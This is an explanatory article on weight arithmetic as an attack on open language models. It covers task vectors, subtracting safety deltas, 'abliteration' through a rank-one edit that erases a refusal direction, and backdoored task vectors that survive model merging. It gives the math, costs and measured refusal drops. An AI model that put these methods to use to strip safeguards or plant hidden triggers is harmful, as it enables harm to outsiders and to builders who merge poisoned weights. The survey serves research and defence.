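# Weight arithmetic as an attack: removing safeguards from open models and planting backdoors that survive merging

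## What is a task vector, and who could misuse one?

Weight arithmetic changes a trained neural network by adding numbers to its parameters or subtracting numbers from them, without further training. Researchers developed it to adapt existing models with little computation, and most people use it to make one model do several tasks or to remove an unwanted behaviour. But someone who has downloaded a language model can also use it to remove the model's safety training, and someone who shares altered weights can plant a hidden behaviour in models that other people build with them.

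### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. Its output depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A large model has many billions of them. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them so that anyone can download, run and change the model. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review, reported that open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in capability and that the gap was shrinking.

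Language models are trained in stages. Pre-training on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as programming or medical questions. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples that pair harmful requests with refusals, and after enough of these the model also refuses similar requests that were not in the examples. It is a safeguard, meaning a measure intended to stop a model from giving harmful help, and it is the main one included in open weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also filter inputs and outputs and close accounts, but these measures don't apply when someone runs the model at home.

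Adjusting every weight of a large model takes more hardware than most people have. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) explains that the method freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices for selected layers. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the small matrices B and A multiply to give a matrix BA of the same shape as W, and the adapted layer uses W + BA. For example, a W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers, but if B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, training sets only 16,000. People share these pairs as small files called adapters, and anyone who downloads one can keep it separate from the model or merge it into W permanently.

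### The task vector and its operations

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the change that fine-tuning makes a name and a set of operations. Write θ₀ for the list of all of a model's weights before some fine-tuning, and θ′ for the same list afterwards. The task vector is the difference, taken weight by weight:

τ = θ′ − θ₀

Applying a task vector τ to a model with weights θ means computing θ + λτ, where the coefficient λ sets the strength. Adding the vector to the starting model with λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. A coefficient between 0 and 1 weakens the vector's effect, and a negative one subtracts the vector. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) points out that the update an adapter makes at each layer equals the fine-tuned weights minus the pre-trained ones, so an adapter is already a task vector in compressed form.

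Suppose that a tiny model has four weights, that fine-tuning it on French text happens to change the first and third, and that fine-tuning it on chess games changes the second and fourth.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| After French training | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| French task vector | +0.20 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
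| After chess training | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chess task vector | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Start + French + chess | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Start + half of French | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Start − French | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Subtracting the French vector from the starting model moves its weights in the opposite direction from French training. Subtracting it from the French-trained model only restores the starting weights. A published chat model is like the French-trained model, because its weights already include the safety training. The task vector for safety training is called a safety delta, and subtracting all of it restores the weights from before that training.

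### Subtracting a behaviour

Ilharco and colleagues used subtraction to reduce how often GPT-2 Large, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, writes toxic text. They first fine-tuned it on comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 from a public dataset, Civil Comments, after which 57% of its output counted as toxic. They then subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, and subtracted that difference from the original model. An automatic classifier scored 1,000 generated texts, and the toxic share fell from 4.8% for the original model to 0.8% for the edited one.

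A broken model might also produce little toxic text, so the researchers also checked perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which measures how badly a model predicts real text (lower is better). It rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Adding a random vector of the same size left toxicity at 4.8% and perplexity at 16.4, so the direction of the change matters. Training the model to do badly on toxic text reduced toxicity to zero, but perplexity rose above ten billion, meaning the model no longer produced usable language. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, the conventional remedy, reduced toxicity to 1.8%, with a perplexity of 17.2.

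They found similar results with CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. Subtracting task vectors one at a time cut the largest version's average accuracy on eight image tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a general test used as the control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

GPT-2 Large is tiny by present standards, and the toxicity figures come from a single dataset and a single classifier. Still, the experiment shows that a task vector can encode a general tendency in how a model writes, as well as a skill such as recognising traffic signs. The procedure doesn't test whether the tendency is bad, so someone who regards refusals as the unwanted behaviour can run the same calculation on them. *LSSF* (2026) already uses the relevant vector for defence. It defines a "safety vector" as the weights of a safety-aligned model minus those of an unsafe one, and adds the low-rank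 part of that vector to models that have lost their refusals during later fine-tuning. An attacker could subtract the vector instead to remove a model's refusals.

### Why the arithmetic works

Adding weight differences can add abilities, even though neural networks are not linear functions of their weights, partly because the models share a starting point. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, does not change what a network computes. Two networks trained from scratch will therefore usually hold similar features in different places, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated things. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights keep the original order and stay close together, which limits the error that averaging adds. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives a bound for the simplest case, the midpoint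 between two trained models. The midpoint's loss, or error, exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most (L/8) × d², where d is the distance between the two sets of weights and L measures how sharply the error surface can curve.

This limits where anyone, including an attacker, can use a task vector. The arithmetic needs two models with the same architecture, and in every experiment by Ilharco and colleagues the models also shared their pre-trained weights. That still leaves many models, because a popular base model has many descendants. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues counted over 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that descended from one version of BERT, an early language model.

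Task vectors also tend to interfere little with each other. In the table above, the French and chess vectors change different weights, so they are orthogonal, which means that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. Ilharco and colleagues measured the angles between real task vectors and found most pairs close to orthogonal. The main exceptions were related tasks, such as two datasets of digits. The researchers speculated that near-orthogonality is why the vectors combine with little interference.

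Another natural guess is that the network's output is approximately linear in its weights near the starting point. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, and any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough distance. If the output were exactly linear over that distance, adding two task vectors would add their effects, and subtracting one would reverse its effect.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this guess on CLIP models and rejected it. They added the task vectors for eight image tasks to the smallest model they used and got an average accuracy of 71.4%. When they applied the same vectors to a straight-line approximation of that model, accuracy dropped to 57.1%, so the curved part of the function was contributing a good deal. What task arithmetic needs, they argued, is a weaker condition that they named weight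 disentanglement. For two tasks with separate kinds of input it says

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁) whenever x is an input of task 1,

and the same with the roles swapped, while on inputs that belong to neither task the model behaves as it did at the start. Each vector, in other words, changes the model's output only on its own territory. They measured how often real models break this rule and found few violations close to the starting weights, but more once the coefficients went above 1. The property was absent in networks with random weights, so it must come from pre-training. Linearity turned out to help without being required. The straight-line version forgot a subtracted task more thoroughly than the real network did, with 14.8% accuracy remaining against 24.0%.

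All of this evidence comes from CLIP models and from tasks whose inputs do not overlap. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also point out that the condition is mathematically equivalent to the success of task arithmetic, so it describes what has to be true more than it explains why. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) notes that nobody yet understands which features of pre-training produce this condition.

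*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves when adding and subtracting task vectors works, without treating the network as linear. The proof covers a small transformer, the design behind current language models, with one layer and one attention head, on yes-or-no tasks. A number α between −1 and 1 describes how two tasks relate. They are irrelevant to each other when α is zero, aligned when it is positive, so that learning one helps with the other, and contradictory when it is negative. Adding the second task's vector produces a model good at both tasks if α is zero or positive and the coefficient is large enough (at least 1 − α plus a small constant), but no coefficient works if α is negative. Subtracting a task's vector removes that task and spares the other when the two are irrelevant or contradictory, and this becomes harder the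 more closely they are aligned. The guarantees also hold when a low-rank approximation replaces the full task vector, which is some support for doing the arithmetic with adapters.

An image experiment with coloured digits matched the theory. With irrelevant tasks, subtraction reduced accuracy on the unwanted task to about 50%, which is chance, and left accuracy on the other at 95%. With aligned tasks, no coefficient the researchers tried could separate the two. They then trained Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on three novels and subtracted the vector for the first Harry Potter book. Overlap between the model's output and the real text fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book, and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*.

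The proof covers a far simpler object than any model in use, and the novels are a small test. They suggest that the damage from subtracting refusal should depend on what else in the model resembles refusal. An attacker can remove refusal with little other damage if it is largely separate from the skills that make a model useful, but if they overlap, the edited model should get visibly worse at other things. The theory does not establish which is true of large language models, and Song and Zheng list the behaviour of merged models with billions of parameters among the open questions.

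### Merging

Model merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one base model by arithmetic on their weights, without further training. In its plain form it is a weighted sum of task vectors added to the base:

merged weights = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

The λs are the merging coefficients. If they all equal 1/n, the merged model is the simple average of the n models. It is the same size as each original and takes no more compute to run, which is a large part of why people merge models. Ilharco and colleagues found that merging two image models kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate specialists, and that the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%.

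The loss grows with the number of vectors merged because they conflict on some weights. If a third task in the four-weight example needed the first weight to go down by 0.20, it would cancel the French change exactly, and neither task would get the change it needed. Two popular methods reduce such conflicts by removing some of each vector's entries. TIES-Merging keeps only the largest changes in each vector, picks one sign for each weight, and averages the changes that agree with that sign. DARE drops a random share of each vector's entries and scales up the rest to compensate.

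Merging encourages people to use weights from strangers. In one experiment, Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face for models compatible with their own and found 427 candidates. They tried adding each candidate's task vector and kept whichever did best on held-out test data. Average accuracy on four language tasks rose from 78.1% to 78.6%. They judged the vectors only on usefulness, which is reasonable in research but would also suit someone trying to distribute a harmful one.

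### Two kinds of attacker

One kind of attacker edits their own copy of an open model to remove its safeguards. They control the weights, the choice of task vector, the coefficient, and the number of attempts, and they can test each result and start again from the original file if it doesn't work. They don't need to deceive anyone, and the developer can neither see the edit nor recall the weights. They can subtract a safety delta, fine-tune the refusals away, or delete a refusal direction, which is a direction in the model's internal activations whose removal makes the model refuse far less. Fine-tuning was cheap early on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. It also describes a study that did something similar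 to a closed model through the fine-tuning service its developer sold, so the attack doesn't require open weights, though they make it much cheaper and impossible to undo.

The people harmed are outsiders whom the attacker targets with the model's help. The attacker knows how the model has been edited. If its maker publishes the edited model with an honest description, the people who download it know too, and the same attack has a wider reach.

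The other kind of attacker supplies altered weights to people who do not know what is in them. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) describes a supplier who publishes one fine-tuned model that performs well enough on some ordinary task for people to want to use it. The model contains a hidden backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The supplier has the public base weights and fully controls the training of their own model, but does not know which other models will go into the merge, which merging method the builder will use, or what the coefficients will be. If a builder averages ten models, the supplier's changes are reduced to a tenth of their strength, which is one reason most simple backdoors fade in merging. *RogueMerge* (2026) makes much the same assumptions, with one malicious task vector among benign ones and an attacker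 who has no control over what happens downstream.

The builder chooses the merging method and the coefficients, but has only the submitted models to go by. They do not know whether any contribution carries a backdoor, what would trigger it, or what data the contributors trained on. The harm falls on the builder and the builder's users. Pawlak and colleagues mention backdoors that get past authentication, let harmful content through moderation filters, or expose private data. The hidden behaviour can also be a loss of safeguards. *RogueMerge* includes jailbreaking, which means getting past a model's refusals, among the attacks that a malicious task vector can enable in the merged model, so a builder who wanted a model that refuses harmful requests could unknowingly distribute one that does not.

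Nobody can stop a person from editing their own copy of a model, so any protection has to be built into the weights before release and has to hold against someone with unlimited tries. A malicious supplier's victims, by contrast, want the defence to work, and they can inspect what they download, reject it, or try to repair it.

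## Why can refusal be subtracted from a model's weights?

Developers of open models often publish two versions, the base model that pre-training produced and the chat model that fine-tuning made from it. If θ₀ stands for the base weights and θ_chat for the chat weights, the task vector for all the fine-tuning together is τ_chat = θ_chat − θ₀. Subtracting it from the chat model gives

θ_chat − τ_chat = θ₀

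which is the base model again. An attacker gains nothing from this, because anyone can already download the base model. If the developer kept the base model private, outsiders can't calculate the difference in the first place.

Wherever the base model is public, a model without refusal training is public too. But a base model is awkward to use, because it is likely to follow a question with another question, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) note in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. It may also refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a LessWrong post, reports a test of three base models on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Commenters objected that two of the three were probably not pure base models, since developers now filter unsafe text out of pre-training data and sometimes add instruction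 examples to it. But the third, LLaMA 1, was pre-trained on data that predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the requests. A base model predicts plausible text, and a refusal is a plausible reply from an assistant asked for something harmful.

What an attacker wants is a model that follows instructions as well as the chat model does and doesn't refuse. Suppose the chat vector is the sum of a useful part and a safety delta:

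τ_chat = τ_useful + τ_safety

Then θ_chat − τ_safety = θ₀ + τ_useful, the unpublished model the attacker wants. Finding τ_safety is difficult because the total change from fine-tuning can be split into two vectors in infinitely many ways. If fine-tuning raised some weight by 0.3, the useful part might be 0.2 and the safety part 0.1, or the useful part 0.5 and the safety part −0.2. The published files contain only the total, and developers usually train helpfulness and refusal over several rounds without releasing the intermediate weights.

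The attacker therefore needs an estimate of the safety delta, and subtracting it must leave the model's behavior on ordinary requests almost unchanged. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this second condition weight disentanglement. Here, the two tasks are responding to harmful requests and responding to ordinary ones. If the same weight changes make a model both helpful and cautious, subtracting them will make it less helpful as well as less cautious.

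### A single refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found a way to remove refusal without estimating the safety delta. Their method uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Activations change with the text, while the weights stay fixed. For each word or word fragment, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. A direction is a fixed pattern in such a list, and an activation can contain more or less of it, just as a place on a map can be more or less far to the north-east. The researchers find the refusal direction by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

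The researchers studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse from example answers and others from preferences between answers. In each model, the researchers found one direction that they could erase from the activations to make the model mostly stop refusing harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

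Erasing something from a network can stop a behaviour merely by damaging other parts that the behaviour depends on. The second test, adding the direction, made the models fluently refuse requests they normally answer, which is much harder to explain as damage.

Safety training does not seem to create this direction. Arditi and colleagues tested the directions they had found in four chat models on the matching base models. There too, activations pointed strongly along the direction on harmful requests and weakly on harmless ones. They concluded that fine-tuning connects a representation the base model already has to refusal. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that erasing the direction from the base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 stopped those models' refusals as well, though it didn't work on LLaMA 1. Erasing the direction can therefore remove more than subtracting a perfectly estimated safety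 delta would, because it also removes refusals that existed before chat training.

### One direction as a weight difference

This erasing happens while the model runs, so it requires altering the software that runs the model. Arditi and colleagues showed that a permanent change to the weights has exactly the same effect.

Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let x be an activation. The number rᵀx measures how much of r the activation contains, and r rᵀx is that component written as a vector. Erasing it gives

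x′ = x − r rᵀx

Now take a weight matrix W that receives an input t and adds Wt to the running total. Erasing r from its contribution gives Wt − r rᵀWt, which equals (W − r rᵀW)t. The edited matrix is therefore

W′ = W − r rᵀW

and its output never contains any of r, whatever the input. If every matrix that adds to the running total has this form, the direction never appears in it, and there is nothing left to erase while the model runs.

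A two-dimensional case shows what happens to the numbers. Let the refusal direction be r = (1, 0), the first coordinate, and let

W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]]

Then rᵀW is the first row, (2, 1), and r rᵀW = [[2, 1], [0, 0]]. Subtracting gives

W′ = [[0, 0], [0, 3]]

and the weight difference is

W′ − W = [[−2, −1], [0, 0]]

For the input (1, 1), the original matrix produces (3, 3) and the edited one produces (0, 3). The edit sets the refusal coordinate to zero and leaves the other unchanged.

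The difference has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. A rank-one difference can still change many weights, and a real refusal direction mixes many coordinates. With r = (0.6, 0.8) and the same W, the difference is [[−0.72, −1.8], [−0.96, −2.4]]. All four weights change, but the second row is still the first multiplied by 4/3.

A rank-one difference is also the smallest possible adapter, in which B has one column and A has one row. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, it takes 2,000 numbers to store. Once someone has computed it, they can add it to the weights like any task vector, even though no training produced it.

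Repeating the rank-one edit does nothing, because W′ has no component along r left to remove. Subtracting a task vector twice, by contrast, moves the weights twice as far, and too large a coefficient can wreck the model.

The edit also removes only as much of the refusal direction as each activation contains, which is little on harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues compared the edit with subtracting a fixed amount of the direction from every activation. Both stopped refusals about equally well, but the fixed subtraction pushed activations on harmless requests to values the model does not normally produce. On ordinary answers that Llama 3 8B had written, prediction error rose from 0.195 to 0.441 with the fixed subtraction, but only to 0.213 with the edit.

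Arditi and colleagues estimated that editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. Unlike fine-tuning, the method needs no examples of harmful answers. They argued that it makes safeguards only slightly easier to remove, since people already knew that fine-tuning could strip them from open weights. They described the work as an existence proof. They chose the direction using rules of thumb, and larger or later models might not behave the same way. They also could not say what the direction represents. It might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

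### What the direction controls

Later work suggests that the refusal direction mostly represents refusal rather than harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and found a second direction, for harmfulness. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction averaged about 0.1, where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 that they are at right angles.

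Pushing a harmless request along either direction could make a model refuse it, so counting refusals could not show whether the two directions had different functions. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't, so judging a prompt harmful now meant giving an affirmative answer. Pushing harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answers from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". With harmful requests, reversing the harmfulness direction produced "No", but reversing the refusal direction did not.

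They also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and measured how strongly the activations still marked those requests as harmful. The measure hardly changed, although the models now complied. Refusal therefore looks like a late and fairly separate step. The model uses its information about the subject to represent a request as harmful, and a later step turns that representation into a refusal. An attacker can remove the later step without removing that information, which would explain why the edit reduces general ability so little.

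Describing refusal as a single direction is still too simple. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, and each direction within a cone controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. Some kinds concerned safety, such as refusing hate speech or help with crime. Others involved questions that were incomplete or that assumed the model had a body. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and the safety directions were closer to each other than to the rest.

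Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, with a similar trade-off between the two, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. Joad and colleagues traced this to a core of internal features that all kinds of refusal share, plus specialised features that shape the style. Removing the safety direction was more selective, as safety refusals collapsed but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. An attacker has little reason to mind these remaining refusals, since a model that points out a missing detail in a question is more useful than one that guesses.

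### Evidence that safety overlaps with general ability

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found no set of directions that holds a model's safety and nothing else, which seems to rule out subtracting refusal from a model's weights. Several proposed defences assume that such directions exist and are meant to protect them while users fine-tune the rest of the model.

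They worked with five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters each, and defined the safety delta in two ways. The first was the published chat model's weights minus its base model's, which contains everything that fine-tuning changed. For the second, they fine-tuned the base model on safe answers only and subtracted the base weights from the result, which should contain less general instruction-following. They then split each difference into rank-one pieces, ordered by size, and treated the largest as the candidate safety subspace.

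In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the safe models further, either on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace. The subspace captured equal shares of the two changes, whereas a subspace specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful one. In both cases, the captured part had a somewhat stronger effect than an equal share along random directions. They took this to mean that any training has a strong effect along the largest directions.

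The advantage over random directions was sometimes small. A language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 1.90, compared with 1.92 and 1.83. These results are stronger evidence that the subspace is not specific to safety than that it is special in some other way.

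The second experiment resembled the situation a defender would face. The researchers mixed harmful answers into the mathematics data, so a single fine-tuning run taught both. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised mathematics accuracy from 74% to 81% and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96. They then removed the part of the change that lay inside the candidate subspace, hoping to reduce harmfulness and keep the gain in mathematics. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together, and removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and lowered accuracy less.

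Next they stopped assuming that they should look in the largest pieces of the safety delta, and measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlap. Harmful training and safety training have opposite effects on the same behaviour, so if safety had its own region of the weights, these two should overlap most. With the published chat models, the strongest overlap was instead between harmful and mathematical training. That might be partly because both runs started from the chat model, while the safety delta started from the base model. But with the models the researchers had safety-trained themselves, the strongest overlap was between mathematical training and safety training, which started from different weights. The pattern held in individual layers and under a different method of safety training.

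The last experiment compared a model's activations on mathematics prompts and two sets of harmful prompts. The activations for all three sets overlapped more than chance would predict, and those for the two harmful sets were not consistently more similar to each other than to those for the mathematics prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that safety is not linearly separable from general learning in either weights or activations.

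### Whether the two findings conflict

Read literally, that conclusion contradicts Arditi and colleagues, who switched refusal off by removing one dimension. Distinguishing refusal from safe behavior resolves much of the conflict. To behave safely, a model has to understand what someone is asking, know what could hurt people, and choose a harmless answer that still helps. These abilities draw on the same knowledge and language skills as everything else the model does, so training them unsurprisingly changes the same weights as training in mathematics. Refusal is one response the model can give after assessing a request, and removing one dimension can disable that response even if the abilities behind the assessment share weights with other skills.

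The methods also measure different things. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by size, but a small direction can still decide a behaviour. For example, two groups of points on a sheet of paper might both spread from −10 to 10 horizontally, with every point in the first group at height 1 and every point in the second at height −1. The main direction of both groups is horizontal, so a comparison of main directions finds complete overlap, even though height separates the groups perfectly. Activations on harmful and harmless requests could likewise share their largest directions while differing along a small one that controls refusal.

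The smallest weight subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested contained 1% of the available directions, or 40 in a matrix with 4,000. A single important direction could be lost among those 40 or lie outside them. Their experiments are strong evidence that taking the largest parts of a safety delta doesn't isolate safety, but much weaker evidence that no small, separable piece exists. For refusal, the tests on 13 models show that one does.

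If safety training and mathematical training share directions, Li and colleagues' proof suggests that subtracting a whole safety delta should also remove some of the model's mathematical ability, whereas a rank-one edit aimed at refusal should do less damage. Defenders have a harder problem than attackers, because they want to preserve safe behaviour as a whole, and the overlap makes it harder to filter harm out of later training.

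How easily safety can be separated from a model's other abilities may also depend on how the developer trained it. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the directions that safety training changes with the main directions of the original weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 when the training used LoRA and generally above 0.4 when it adjusted every weight. The paper presents the low figure as an advantage, because a nearly orthogonal safety patch leaves the model's other abilities intact. In an open model this is also a weakness, because someone can probably subtract the patch without harming those abilities. If the developer publishes the patch as a separate adapter, a user can leave it off.

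The answer may also depend on how researchers describe the activations. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that safety is entangled with other things in a model's ordinary activations but becomes separable after a sparse autoencoder rewrites them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates each activation into a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. If that is right, overlap in the original activations doesn't prove that the underlying features are inseparable.

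Even the rank-one edit affects more than refusal. In all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited, accuracy fell on TruthfulQA, a test that includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories. These subjects are close to the ones models learn to refuse, so overlap with refusal would be most likely to appear on this test.

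## How completely do these edits remove safeguards, and what else do they change?

Arditi and colleagues tested their edit on models of up to 72 billion parameters, all released by 2024. Researchers have since repeated the experiment on larger and newer models, usually under the name abliteration, practitioners' term for removing a refusal direction from the weights. They typically give the original and edited models the same harmful requests and count refusals using a judge, which can be a list of stock phrases, a small classifier or another language model.

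### A model with 320 billion parameters

Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, edited GLM-5.3-Flash, an open mixture-of-experts model from Z.ai with about 320 billion parameters. Most of its layers contain 288 small networks called experts and use only eight of them, plus one shared expert, for each word fragment. Nobody had shown before that removing a single direction would work on this design.

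The three researchers work for Continuum AI, which published the edited weights before the paper came out. They withheld their editing code, so outsiders can test the edited model but would have to rebuild the method to repeat the edit. The company also has an interest in showing that its edited model is as capable as the original.

Their main test used seven sets of 50 to 150 harmful requests. A language model from a different developer, DeepSeek, labelled each reply as a refusal, a compliant answer or unfinished. Unfinished replies did not count as refusals. The original model refused 92% to 100% of the requests in six of the sets and 51% in the seventh, where many questions were sensitive but not harmful. After the edit, it refused between 8% and 48% of the requests in each set. Across 799 requests, the edit removed 546 refusals and added two. The edited model also answered all 250 harmless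 requests in a separate set, six of which the original had refused.

As a control, Shi and colleagues removed a random direction instead of the refusal direction. On one test set, the model then refused 98.7% of requests, compared with 99.3% before any change and 32% without the refusal direction. Changing this many weights therefore doesn't by itself stop a model from refusing, although they tried only one random direction.

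Shi and colleagues also divided the weights that the edit changes into three groups and removed the direction from each group separately. The original model refused 94.9% of 256 harmful requests. Editing one group at a time reduced that rate by 3.9, 1.6 and 14.8 percentage points, which adds up to 20.3. Editing all three together reduced it by 77.6 points, so about three quarters of the effect appeared only in combination. This is probably because any unedited group continues to supply the direction to later layers. Shi and colleagues warn that these numbers measure the edit's effect, not where the model stores refusal. Still, an evaluator who edits part of a model and sees little change can't conclude from this that its safeguards are robust.

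After the full edit, the model still refused some harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, a public set of such requests, it refused 62% of those about violence, 50% about sexual content and 48% about hate and harassment, but only 15% about illegal goods and services. On HarmBench, another public set, it refused three of 19 chemical and biological requests and none of 31 about cybercrime. These samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for violence runs from 43% to 78%. If the pattern is real, refusals that guard against the most destructive uses survived less well than those about violence, sexual content and hate.

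The researchers tried to remove the remaining refusals by fitting one to 12 directions to requests about violence, sexual content and hate. Refusal in these categories fell from 98.6% to 20–47%, depending on the attempt. More of the replies ran out of space before answering, which lowers the refusal rate without making the model more helpful. Nobody knows what in the model produces the refusals that remain, or whether other large models have them.

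### Older and newer models

People who make these edits often claim that newer models resist them better. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. Two pairs were from Qwen and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral, and the models had 4 to 32 billion parameters. Young produced 42 edited models using several editing methods, each with the same nominal search budget, then gave them 972 harmful requests and used the WildGuard classifier to label refusals.

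The average refusal rate fell from 80% in the original models to 32% in the edited ones, but the edited models varied widely. One refused 0.6% of the requests, while another refused 90%, slightly more than its original.

The newer models were not consistently harder to edit. After edits that remove one or a few directions, the newer model in each pair refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than the older one. After edits that fit the weight change by optimisation, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. In three of the five pairs, the newer model had already refused 13 to 18 points more before editing, so part of the apparent resistance to editing comes from a higher starting point.

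The choice of test requests could reverse a result. With the direction-removing methods, the newer Gemma model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on Young's own set of requests for malicious code, but 7 points less on the public test sets. When Young repeated the search on the smallest pair with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25. Most of the other results come from a single run, so a 10-point difference between two models may be due to chance.

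A patient attacker can also remove more refusal than these experiments suggest, because each figure measures only what was left after one fixed search. Other people had published edited versions of the same original models, and Young tested eight of them. Four refused less than Young's own best version, and their average ability was within a point of the original's. In one case, the public version refused 0.7% of requests, while Young's best refused 10.8%.

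### Loss of ability

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) covered 16 models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, but mostly examined which of them the editing software could process. Only three had scores from before and after editing. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense changed by less than 2 points, but changes in school mathematics scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8.

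The gain is about the size of the test's standard error, so it is probably noise, but the loss is too large for that. Yi 1.5 9B's score fell from 70.9% to 52.1%. Young suggests that mathematical reasoning and refusal may share some mechanisms, which would fit the overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found between mathematical and safety training. But two other edits of the same model left its mathematics score within 2 points of the original. The damage therefore depended on the editing method, unless those two edits also removed less refusal. The comparison doesn't show whether they did, because it reports refusal rates for only one of the methods.

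Later measurements mostly found small losses. In Young's 2026 study, the 42 edited models' average scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points. Shi and colleagues ran four tests on the 320-billion-parameter model and found changes of at most 1 point, all within chance variation. But each test used a sample of 150 to 500 questions, and the general knowledge result is still compatible with a loss of 3.7 points.

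Edits can also badly damage a model's abilities. In a separate control experiment, Young altered one method to remove the direction more thoroughly. On the newer Gemma model, this cut refusal by a further 20 points, but the model's average ability was 21 points below the original's, and its score on one programming test fell by 53 points.

People who edit models often check for side effects by measuring how much the edit changes the first word of replies to harmless requests. But a model can begin its answers as before and still reason worse later, and in Young's 2026 data this measure had no correlation with lost ability. A measure covering whole replies correlated with it only moderately.

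### Changes in disposition

Ability tests can miss changes in how a model decides when no answer is clearly right. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes by asking models to predict whether share prices would rise or fall. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. Each model made every prediction five times, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 overall. Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, so if two models given the same evidence consistently differ, the difference reflects inclination more than skill.

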